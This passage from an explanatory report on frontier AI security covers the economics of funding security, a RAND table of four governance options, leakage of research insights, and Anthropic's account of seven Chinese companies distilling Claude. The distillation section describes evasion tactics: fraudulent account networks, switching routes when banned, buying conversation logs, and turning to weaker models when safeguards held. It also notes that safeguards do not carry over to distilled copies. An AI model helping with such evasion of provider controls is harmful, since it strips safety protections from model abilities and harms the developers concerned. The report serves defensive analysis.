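Nevo gives an economic reason for public funding of security. A developer suffers only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model. If a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, for example, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't fall. Companies will therefore buy too little security even if each one acts sensibly.

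These arguments are convincing for SL5 but much weaker for cheaper controls. Blocking portable drives, deleting spare copies and choosing approvers at random wouldn't make a developer lose its lead, but losing its weights might. Competition can even improve security. According to GovAI, Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's protections if they work better and cost about the same, and it has not lowered any of its existing protections.

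*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares seven American systems for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It derives four options for AI.

| Option | Who would take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
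| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that choose to | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on case studies and interviews. Only the first option, which would need a new law, aims to protect models from hostile states. It would include inspections, penalties and break-in attempts by government hackers. Under the fourth, companies would regulate themselves but could get intelligence about threats and help with vetting.

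Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will be. For someone who fears a catastrophe, the NSA's record supports the first option, mainly because that option includes inspections. It took an inspector with access to the buildings to find that some of the agency's most important post-Snowden reforms weren't working. But the NSA is itself a government agency, so government involvement doesn't guarantee security without an independent check.

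### Research ideas leak more easily

Even perfect containment of the weights would not protect the ideas behind them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways algorithmic insights could leak. The experts consulted for the paper thought that methods relying on people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some of these leaks happen without a spy, when an employee says too much at a conference or a party.

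Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people understand the whole of an important method. The CIA's hacking tools lacked such divisions, so one thief could reach most of them. The researchers also set out five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as a formal programme against insider threats. The top two would restrict researchers' travel and conversations and might need government help.

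Protecting ideas would slow research more than protecting the weights to the same level, because researchers rarely need to read a weight file but constantly need to talk to one another. A developer could sensibly aim for the fourth level of protection for its weights and the second for most of its ideas, a combination the researchers also mention.

### Copying a model through its public interface

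Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, doesn't require the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that seven Chinese companies have done this with Claude since February, against Anthropic's rules. It gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
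|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The counts also include only what Anthropic noticed and could attribute, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. There are no counts for the other two companies. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations.

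Blocking one route tended to shift the copying to another, much as contraband moves from the prison gate to the air. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Zhipu gave up copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the model's safeguards were too strong, and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. One developer's stronger defences can therefore shift copying to its competitors.

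Distillation doesn't reproduce the original model, and Anthropic doesn't say how close the copies came. But its research found that distillation could improve a model considerably with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over.

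Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, looks for networks of related accounts and sometimes demands proof of identity. These measures make copying harder, but a company that sells answers can't withhold them from every customer who might train on them. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. Restricting access protects a model's abilities as well as its weights, but the developer gives up most of the income it could earn from selling the model.
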